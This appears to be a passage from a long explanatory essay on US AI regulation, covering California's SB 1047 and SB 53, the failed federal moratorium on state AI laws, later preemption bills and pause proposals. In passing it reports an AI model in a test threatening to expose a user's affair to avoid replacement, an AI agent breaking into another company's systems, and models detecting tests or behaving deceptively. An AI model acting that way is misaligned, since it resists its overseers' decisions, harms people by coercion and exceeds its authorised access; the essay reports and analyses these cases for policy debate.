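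Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This would be a good objection to a law about hiring or credit, but it is less persuasive against SB 1047, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window.

He wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 partly provided for this, since a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, which would have risen only with inflation. As training became cheaper, developers could have built equally capable models for less than the minimum, and the agency could not have brought those models under the law.

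Newsom insisted that any solution be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Forecasters can provide that analysis for capabilities, as METR's trend shows, but nobody has a comparable trend for catastrophic harm. A governor who required one before acting would probably have to wait until a catastrophe had happened.

### What older technologies can teach

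After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by three California scholars and policy experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on particular bills. It argued that lawmakers should use simulations, projections and history as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred. It noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and no comparable theory describes future AI.

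Their closest historical case is the early internet, which its designers built for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about poor computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of the machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as more people and businesses joined the network.

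The report draws a different lesson from tobacco and oil. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Cigarette companies confirmed it in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. These cases are a good argument for making AI developers disclose what they know, but a weaker one for regulating capabilities that the developers have no evidence about either.

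Bommasani and colleagues also cite seat belts as a successful safety rule that did not make cars less useful. But the US government did not require them in new cars until 1968, after more than half a century of deaths in car crashes. Legislators were responding to a familiar harm, so the example does not show that they could have chosen the right rule in advance.

The report found that evidence of danger from AI had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory. Waiting a few more months would therefore have given a legislator better evidence without making the decision simpler.

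### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
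| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who updates the scope | A state agency, every year | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

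Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be. It protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a serious danger.

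The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions made to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology must instead recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

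SB 53 did little to answer Newsom's objections about scope and adaptability. It still selects models by computation, exempts smaller companies from most duties, and is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. The main change is that it requires less of developers. If a disclosure rule covers the wrong models, it wastes some staff time, whereas a ban on release could keep a useful model off the market.

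SB 53's narrower definitions may also leave out serious warning signs. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage, SB 53 probably requires a report only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. This condition could exclude break-ins like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047 would have covered any autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

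The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states while some members of Congress were trying to block such laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In 2026, Illinois adopted a law that requires audits, a requirement California had dropped.

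### The argument for acting before the harm

The case for anticipatory regulation has four premises:

1. Legislation takes years.
2. Dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner.
3. Some of the harm would be irreversible.
4. Legislators can revise an early rule that turns out to be wrong.

If all four are true, an imperfect law now may be better than a well-informed one that comes too late.

California's experience supports the first premise and makes the second plausible. SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. In that time, METR's task time horizon for the best models rose from a few minutes to about five hours. The third premise is true of an epidemic, but less true of a biased hiring system, since a court can order an employer to stop using the system and to compensate the people it rejected.

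The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described an "evidence dilemma", which Bommasani and colleagues quote. Precautions based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly leap ahead. A government could ease Collingridge's dilemma by keeping AI easy to replace, for example by making sure no hospital depends on a single model, but this would not protect against a sudden leap in a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

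Neither dilemma shows that acting early is right, because both describe costs on each side. A great deal depends on the price of the rule. Counting only the disaster it might prevent, a law is worth its cost if:

reduction in the probability of disaster > cost of the law / cost of the disaster

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion. To break even, a disclosure law that costs $500 million over ten years has to lower the probability by half a percentage point, which is half of a 1% risk or a twentieth of a 10% risk. A licensing law that costs $20 billion, mostly because it delays useful products, has to lower it by 20 points. Even if it eliminated a 10% risk, it would cost twice as much as it saved. Uncertain forecasts can therefore justify a cheap law more easily than an expensive one, provided the cheap law does reduce the risk.

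### Rules that miss their target

Legislators may target the wrong danger when they regulate a system nobody has built yet. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on cars thought the most serious problem with them was the dust they raised from untarred roads. SB 1047 began to go out of date within months. Bommasani and colleagues report that much of the progress after the veto came from models using more computation while answering, which the bill did not count. SB 53 counts more kinds of training but still leaves out computation during use.

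A mistaken rule can also last a long time, which weakens the fourth premise. In 1865 Britain's Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on a public road. It did not exempt light motor cars until 1896. The EU amended its AI Act much faster, but companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it as a barrier to new rivals. A sunset clause would force legislators to reconsider a law by ending it on a set date unless they renewed it. SB 53 has no such clause, and the Legislature can ignore the yearly recommendations.

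Companies pay to comply as soon as a law takes effect, while the benefits depend on dangers that may be years away or may never appear. The cost is also harder for small firms to bear. A safety team that costs $5 million a year is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million.

SB 53 exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its full duties, which weakens the objection that such laws favour incumbents. Incumbents still have some advantage, because a growing firm has to take on the full duties when it passes the threshold, while its larger rivals have already set up their compliance teams. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could mean that the duties were workable or that they cost the leading companies little. Both are plausible, since the legislators found that the major developers already published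 safety frameworks.

### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They prefer policies that would help under many forecasts to policies that depend on one forecast being right.

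Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of the defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that someone has sent the same message to 100,000 strangers. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few systems.

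They support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so their position is closer to SB 53 than it may appear. It is a stronger argument against SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing other people from misusing their models.

Resilience works best when the first harms are small enough to learn from, as with most fraud. The first engineered epidemic, however, could kill millions. Screening DNA orders and improving disease surveillance would help even then, but governments have to pay for them before an attack, so resilience requires some foresight too. But better disease surveillance would be useful even if no AI-assisted attack ever came.

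### Duties that start with a tested capability

An if-then commitment sets a rule early but postpones most of its burden. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a rule under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and must delay deployment if needed. The paper argues that people can accept such a rule without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. Someone who expects no model to have capability X before 2040 should expect the rule to require little beyond testing until then.

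Such a rule can also be better targeted than a compute threshold, because the duty depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it was built. According to an article in Transformer, a proposal for evidence-based AI policy has much the same structure, with a blueprint that matches possible capabilities or harms to government responses. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks of roughly this kind. But each developer chooses its own X and Y, and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

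The trigger has to measure the right thing. A trigger based on the virology test would have taken effect in April 2025, when o3 outscored the experts, while one based on novices completing the core laboratory tasks probably would not have taken effect that summer. The laboratory trial was more realistic but too slow to keep up with new models. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may underestimate what they would do in real use.

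It also has to leave enough time to respond. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe trigger is:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^((time between tests + time to build safeguards) / doubling time)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its task time horizon reaches 40 hours, the developer tests every six months, and the safeguards take another six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 196.5 days, METR's slow rate, the trigger for action should be about 11 hours. If it doubles every 88.6 days, METR's fast rate, the trigger should be 2.3 hours, or almost ten hours if the safeguards are ready in advance. An if-then commitment therefore requires a forecast of how fast the capability will grow, though not of when the danger will arrive.

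Vague triggers are easy to explain away. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate. Companies may have ignored the warning because acting on it would have been expensive, or because they had learned that deception in a laboratory test was less dangerous than it would have sounded in 2020. With a precise trigger, they would at least have had to defend that change of mind in public.

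Developers do not yet have reliable tests and safeguards for every capability that worries people. In another Carnegie essay, Karnofsky (2024) argues that developers should release early versions of their risk management practices and improve them through experience. A company can revise its practices more easily than a legislature can amend a law, which is a good reason to keep the technical details out of the statute. But a developer could also use that flexibility to weaken its commitments.

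Under SB 53, the developer runs its own tests and decides whether a model has crossed the developer's own threshold. A developer that breaks its safety framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. A developer that has spent $1 billion on a model therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Independent auditors could make it harder to act on that incentive, but only if they can rerun the tests themselves instead of just checking the developer's paperwork.

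## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, while California's legislators were working on SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The moratorium, or temporary ban, applied to state regulation and put no limits on developing AI. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress often replaces the state rules it preempts with federal ones, but this bill contained no federal rules for AI companies.

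If the ban had become law with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, it would have lasted until July 2035. A legislator could sensibly vote for it only if she expected states not to need their own AI rules before then, or expected Congress to act if they did.

### What the House text would have barred

The U.S. House of Representatives' version of *HR 1*, a tax and spending bill also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have covered existing laws as well as new ones. States could still have passed AI laws, but nobody could have enforced them until 2035.

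The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. This definition is so broad that an insurer's formula for setting premiums could have qualified, even one in use since the 1980s. The ban would therefore have protected some systems whose effects people already understand, along with those whose future is hard to predict.

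States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits. Such a law could not set requirements for AI on design, data, documentation, liability or tax unless they applied equally to other systems doing a comparable job. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. States could also have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

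*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the ban, presents the conditions about deployment, equal treatment and fees as separate exceptions. On this reading, a consumer protection or civil rights law would survive as long as it treated AI like any other technology. But the bill joined the conditions with the word "and". Read literally, it required a law to meet all of them, and civil rights laws would fail the deployment condition because they were not passed to help companies deploy AI.

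Courts might well have let general laws stand anyway, because a law that never mentions AI arguably does not regulate it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also thought the ban appeared to spare technology-neutral laws. State officials would still have had to defend their laws against companies that preferred the literal reading.

MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* lists the kinds of law that the ban would almost certainly have blocked, including requirements to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, rights to have a human review an automated decision, and bans on using AI to set rents. A state might have tried to save such a rule by making violations a crime, so the ban could have encouraged states to prosecute companies they would otherwise have fined.

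### How the ban failed in the Senate

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome opposition. But a budget bill has to follow the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue. The House had placed the ban beside $500 million for AI and other technology at the Commerce Department, but this connected it only weakly to the budget.

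The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the ban more directly to federal spending. Its text of 5 June would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). MultiState valued the broadband programme at $42 billion. Cruz later called the ban a "temporary pause" and limited the penalty to $500 million of new money, but Democrats argued that the wording still threatened the full $42 billion.

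Whether states had any real choice would have depended on which reading was correct. If Congress divided the money equally among the 50 states, each would lose $840 million under the broader reading and $10 million under the narrower one. California could easily give up $10 million to keep its AI laws. Insurance Journal (2025) described the version that reached the full Senate as affecting only the new $500 million fund.

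Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Inside Privacy reports that she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final round of amendments. MeriTalk quotes her as saying the compromise could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass national protections for children and privacy before it blocked state ones.

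On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed. But halving the ban's length had not saved it, so the senators objected to more than its length.

### The case for a learning period

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) argued that a temporary limit on new rules would give companies room to experiment while officials learned which problems needed regulation. Existing laws would still apply, so prosecutors could, for example, charge someone who used AI to commit fraud.

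Unlike the House text, his proposal would have applied only to certain new rules, not existing laws, and it would have restricted federal as well as state regulation.

Supporters of the House ban argued that conflicting state laws would be costly. Thierer counted more than 900 AI-related bills by the end of March 2025, more than in all of 2024. State bills differed in how they defined "high-risk" uses, developers and AI. When Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law in 2024, he warned that a patchwork of such laws could discourage innovation and competition, and called on Congress to act.

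Counting bills overstates the number of rules a company has to follow. By a later industry count, legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. But even a few laws can conflict. In June 2025 Frazier and Thierer warned about New York and Illinois each adopting its own reporting and audit requirements for AI developers. New York has since adopted reporting requirements and Illinois has adopted audit requirements, and the largest developers now have to follow at least three states' rules.

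Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with local regulation. Their experience shows that companies can operate under differing local rules, but these industries also have national safety rules, some of which override state law. As Frazier and Thierer note, medical device makers don't face 50 different approval systems. But that comparison does not support the House text, because a federal agency regulates medical devices, and the House would have put nothing in place of the state AI laws.

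A patchwork of state laws would burden small firms most. Google can hire lawyers in every state, but a company with 20 employees may decide to sell its product in only a few. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, finds this argument persuasive and notes that the EU was preparing to cut back its privacy law after evidence that smaller firms were struggling with the paperwork. Many small firms make hiring software, so the argument is strong against state rules that regulate it differently. It is much weaker against laws like SB 53, which exempts smaller firms from most of its duties.

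Supporters also feared that regulation would help China catch up. Thierer quoted the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, who said the United States had to "win the battle against China" and would not do so by regulating like Europe or California. The House text would have blocked state laws that could plausibly affect that competition, such as one that delayed new frontier models by a year, as well as laws that would hardly affect it, such as one that makes a landlord explain an automated rejection.

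AEI, a conservative think tank, also argued that blocking state AI laws would pressure Congress to act, because its members could no longer avoid difficult decisions by pointing to what the states were doing. This might have worked, but it would have risked leaving people unprotected, since the bill set no deadline for Congress to act.

The best-known estimate of what preemption would save came in November 2025, a few months after the vote, from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He calculated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relied on the association's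 own assumptions.

Federal taxes take about 17% of American output, so to raise an extra $561 billion in tax, preemption would have to add about $3.3 trillion to output over the decade, or roughly 1% of output each year. State laws may slow AI adoption, but nobody knows by how much, because most of them are new and many companies are still working out how to use AI. The $561 billion estimate is a ten-year forecast of AI's effects, with the same weaknesses as the forecasts of harm that supporters of the ban considered too speculative to justify regulation.

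### Amodei's reply and the states' objections

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the ban's supporters in the *New York Times* on 5 June 2025. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he understood the worry about inconsistent state laws but considered a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He also argued that blocking state laws without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy.

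As evidence of new risks, he described a test of Anthropic's latest model. The model learned from a user's emails that the user planned to replace it, and it threatened to reveal the user's extramarital affair unless he changed his mind. The test supports the narrower point that companies can discover behaviour that no legislator had considered. It was artificial, though, and does not show how often a model would do this in real use.

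Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard that would require AI developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to explain what they had done to reduce the risks they found. States could pass similar, narrow laws in the meantime, and the federal standard could later replace them. Congress would learn how the technology was developing and could then decide whether to do more.

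Anthropic stood to gain from this proposal. It already published such results voluntarily, so a federal requirement would have added little to its costs while making competitors disclose as much. A company that sells AI also benefits when people believe AI will soon change the world. These interests are a reason to check the details of his standard, but they don't weaken his objection to a ban that would have left Congress no better informed.

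Amodei's two-year forecast is too vague to score, but his argument depends only on there being a reasonable chance that AI will change enough within ten years to make a 2025 decision look badly wrong.

State officials from both parties opposed the ban. MultiState reports that 40 attorneys general signed a letter against it, and that Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator in South Carolina, did not want to leave protecting his constituents to the federal government. The National Conference of State Legislatures told Congress that the ban infringed on states' authority in a "rapidly evolving" field, according to IAPP. These officials had an interest in keeping their power, but they also hear directly from constituents whom AI has harmed.

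The ban also faced a constitutional objection. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that it would have blocked state laws even where they did not conflict with any federal rule. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may regulate companies directly but may not order states to stop legislating. A court might have struck down the ban on that ground, or it might have treated the ban as giving AI companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules, a right Congress can probably grant under its power over interstate commerce.

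### Two conclusions from the same uncertainty

Thierer and Amodei agreed that nobody could predict how AI would develop. Thierer concluded that legislators should not write rules for hypothetical harms, while Amodei thought they should keep their ability to respond to harms they had not foreseen. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer either conclusion, because the harms could turn out smaller or larger than expected.

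A better way to choose is to compare how easily each mistake can be corrected. A state legislature can repeal a bad law, and Congress could have lifted a bad ban before the ten years were up. But lifting the ban early would have required majorities in both chambers, the president's signature and, outside a budget bill, usually 60 votes in the Senate. A minority that supported the ban could therefore have kept it in place long after most legislators had changed their minds.

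An article in the National Law Review argues the opposite, that state laws are hard to remove because interest groups defend them and legislators protect their reputations. Colorado is a partial counterexample, because its legislature replaced the 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. But a company that faces bad laws in ten states needs ten legislatures to change them.

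The bill also did little to ensure that the learning period would produce useful evidence. It did not fund any study of AI's harms, schedule a review or require AI companies to report incidents. Officials would have learned something about what happens without state AI laws, but nothing about how well such laws work. Lichfield argues that letting 50 states try different rules and comparing the results is a better way to learn.

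His suggestion works best for rules on how people use AI. If Illinois restricts hiring software and Indiana does not, researchers can compare what happens to applicants in the two states, although the states also differ in other ways. Researchers can't do this for rules on how companies build frontier models, because a developer usually releases one model nationwide. If California's rules make that model safer, people in Indiana benefit too.

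Lichfield therefore favoured a narrow moratorium on state rules for developers and none on state rules for users. This would remove much of the patchwork that worries developers, and he found most state AI laws were about use anyway. But the gravest harms that forecasters consider, such as AI-assisted epidemics, depend heavily on what developers build and release. The moratorium would leave Congress to address those harms, so it would be much safer if Congress regulated developers at the same time.

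### Two earlier learning periods

Supporters of the ban cited two laws in which Congress had limited regulation of a young industry for a set period. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access and from taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting most safety rules for people who pay to fly into space.

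| | Internet taxes | Safety of spaceflight passengers |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 3 years, to 2001 | 8 years, to 2012 |
| Main extensions | To 2003, 2007 and 2014, then several short ones | To 2015 and 2023, then several short ones, then to 2028 |
| Study that Congress asked for | A 19-member commission, which reported in 2000 | Regular reports on industry standards and an independent assessment |
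| Position in December 2026 | Permanent since 2016 | Still in force |

The expiry dates sometimes made Congress reconsider the internet tax ban. The ban lapsed in November 2003 while senators argued about its scope. Congress renewed it 13 months later and widened it to cover the telephone lines that carried broadband, which some states had been taxing. By 2014 and 2015, however, Congress was extending the ban a few months at a time in spending bills. It then made the ban permanent in a law on customs and trade.

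The 1998 Act also created a commission to study how governments should tax online commerce. A majority of its members wanted to extend the ban, but they fell short of the two-thirds vote needed for a formal recommendation. Congress never settled the related dispute over when states could collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops, and the Supreme Court settled most of it in 2018. This history is weak support for AEI's hope that a ban on state action would force Congress to find a national solution.

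The spaceflight limit shows how a fixed term can be based on a bad forecast. Congress allowed eight years for the industry to gain experience, but by 2012 no American company had flown a paying passenger into space, and regular passenger flights did not begin until 2021. Regulators had almost nothing to learn from then, so extending the period in 2012 was reasonable. With AI, the forecast could easily be wrong in the other direction. If the technology advances faster than expected, regulators will have the evidence they need long before the term ends.

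Later extensions are harder to justify. Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight in October 2014, killing one of its pilots. Thirteen months later, Congress extended the limit to 2023 and asked for an independent assessment of whether the industry was ready for safety rules. RAND carried out the assessment and recommended in 2023 that Congress let the limit expire, but Congress extended it to 2028.

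In both cases, the expiry date made Congress vote again, and sometimes led it to gather evidence or change the details. But Congress still renewed the limit when the evidence was thin or a review had advised against it. Companies that benefit from such a limit have a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while the people it might harm are scattered and may not know about it. A ten-year ban on state AI laws could therefore have lasted much longer than ten years.

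These precedents also involved much less danger to the public. A state that can't collect internet taxes loses revenue, but it can start collecting them once the ban ends. Spaceflight passengers choose to fly and must be told about the risks. The FAA could always regulate to protect people on the ground, and it could restrict a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on board. The AI ban had no comparable exception, so if an AI system had caused a disaster in 2027, the states would still have had to wait until 2035 unless Congress acted sooner.

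### What states have passed since the vote

States kept legislating after July 2025. The table lists some of the laws whose main provisions the House text would probably have blocked.

| State | Adopted | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Bars AI from providing therapy |
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks |
| California (SB 243) | October 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
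| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | Large developers must publish safety protocols and report incidents |
| Colorado | May 2026 | Notices about automated decisions, replacing the broader 2024 law |
| Connecticut (SB 5) | 2026 | A broad AI law, which CCIA asked the governor to veto |
| Illinois | 2026 | Requires audits of frontier developers |

Most of these laws are too recent for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, but they address very different concerns, from suicide to sabotage. A legislator in May 2025 might have decided that the danger of an AI-assisted epidemic was too speculative for a state law. Under the House text, she would have had to apply the same decision to chatbots, which were already talking to lonely teenagers.

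### From the executive order to floor preemption

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered reviving the proposal by adding a version to the annual defence bill, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. That attempt also failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money.

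A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on persuading judges and putting financial pressure on states. By May 2026, the task force existed but the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due within 90 days, had stalled, according to an article in the National Law Review. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have influenced the legislators, but Polis had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it.

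On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework itself did not override any state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that was much closer to a compromise. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but let them continue to regulate how people use it.

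In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check their compliance every six months. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. The draft also gave $300 million over three years to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have overseen these requirements. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft would therefore have produced evidence while restricting the states.

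The draft had a sunset clause that ended both the freeze on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them. This was a cleverer design than a ban that expires alone, because companies would want to renew the freeze and safety advocates would want to renew the audits, so each side would have something to offer the other. But if the two sides failed to agree, the federal rules would lapse just as states began to write replacements. Congress might avoid that by passing one short extension after another.

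Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have regulated businesses that use AI, protected children and set conditions for their own purchases. They would have kept most of their powers to address biased hiring software but lost important powers to address dangerous frontier models.

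In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which overrides state laws weaker than the federal law but leaves more protective ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

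Floor preemption protects against a bad forecast in only one direction. States can add stricter rules if Congress underestimates the danger, but they can't relax the federal rules if Congress overestimates it. The ten-year ban would have protected against the opposite error, shielding companies from excessive state rules but leaving the public exposed if state rules turned out to be necessary.

A federal floor would leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws they complain about, and courts would have to decide which laws were more protective. Suppose federal law required a full incident report within 15 days, and a state required a brief one within 24 hours. The state's rule would give officials an earlier warning but less information. A company could reasonably argue that the federal rule was more protective, and the state could reasonably argue that its own was.

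*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December at which speakers argued the main positions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that a three-year preemption provision in the frontier bill could prevent states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wanted states to keep control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

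Measurements of AI capability support him. METR's task time horizon for the best models grew about 200-fold in the three years to early 2026. But the harms he wanted states to handle may not grow nearly that fast, and faster change also makes a state's detailed rules more likely to be out of date before they take effect. Such rapid growth is a better argument for revising AI laws often than for leaving them to the states.

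Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, answered that preemption was not a goal in itself and that companies needed a consistent national approach. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. He said some services might withdraw from certain states if compliance became too difficult. His example shows why someone needs to reconcile conflicting rules, but it doesn't answer Fiefia's objection, because a national standard can also go out of date and Congress may be slow to revise it.

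Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts. None of the three was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within the next year. If it does not, the 2025 ban, had it passed, would by then have frozen most state AI laws for a quarter of its ten years with no comprehensive federal law to replace them.

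## Pausing AI development for a fixed term or until conditions are met

The House bill of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Other people have proposed the opposite kind of moratorium, a temporary ban on developing more capable AI. Some proposals set a date for lifting the ban and others set conditions, but both kinds depended on assumptions about how fast AI would advance and how long it would take to make it safe.

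### Six months from GPT-4

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute published it on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

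During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Developers were also to help governments set up AI regulators and track large stocks of computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling existing products and continue other AI research.

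Six months might have been long enough to draft safety rules but was far too short to build a regulator. EU legislators took three years to adopt the AI Act. The letter did not explain what should happen if the work was unfinished when the six months ended in September.

GPT-4 was also hard to apply as a limit. The letter referred to more "powerful" systems and the FAQs to "larger" ones, but OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the amount of computation used to train it, so a rival could not be sure whether its next model would break the pause. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it.

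Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper the letter cites in its first footnote, replied that the letter distracted from harm AI was already causing.

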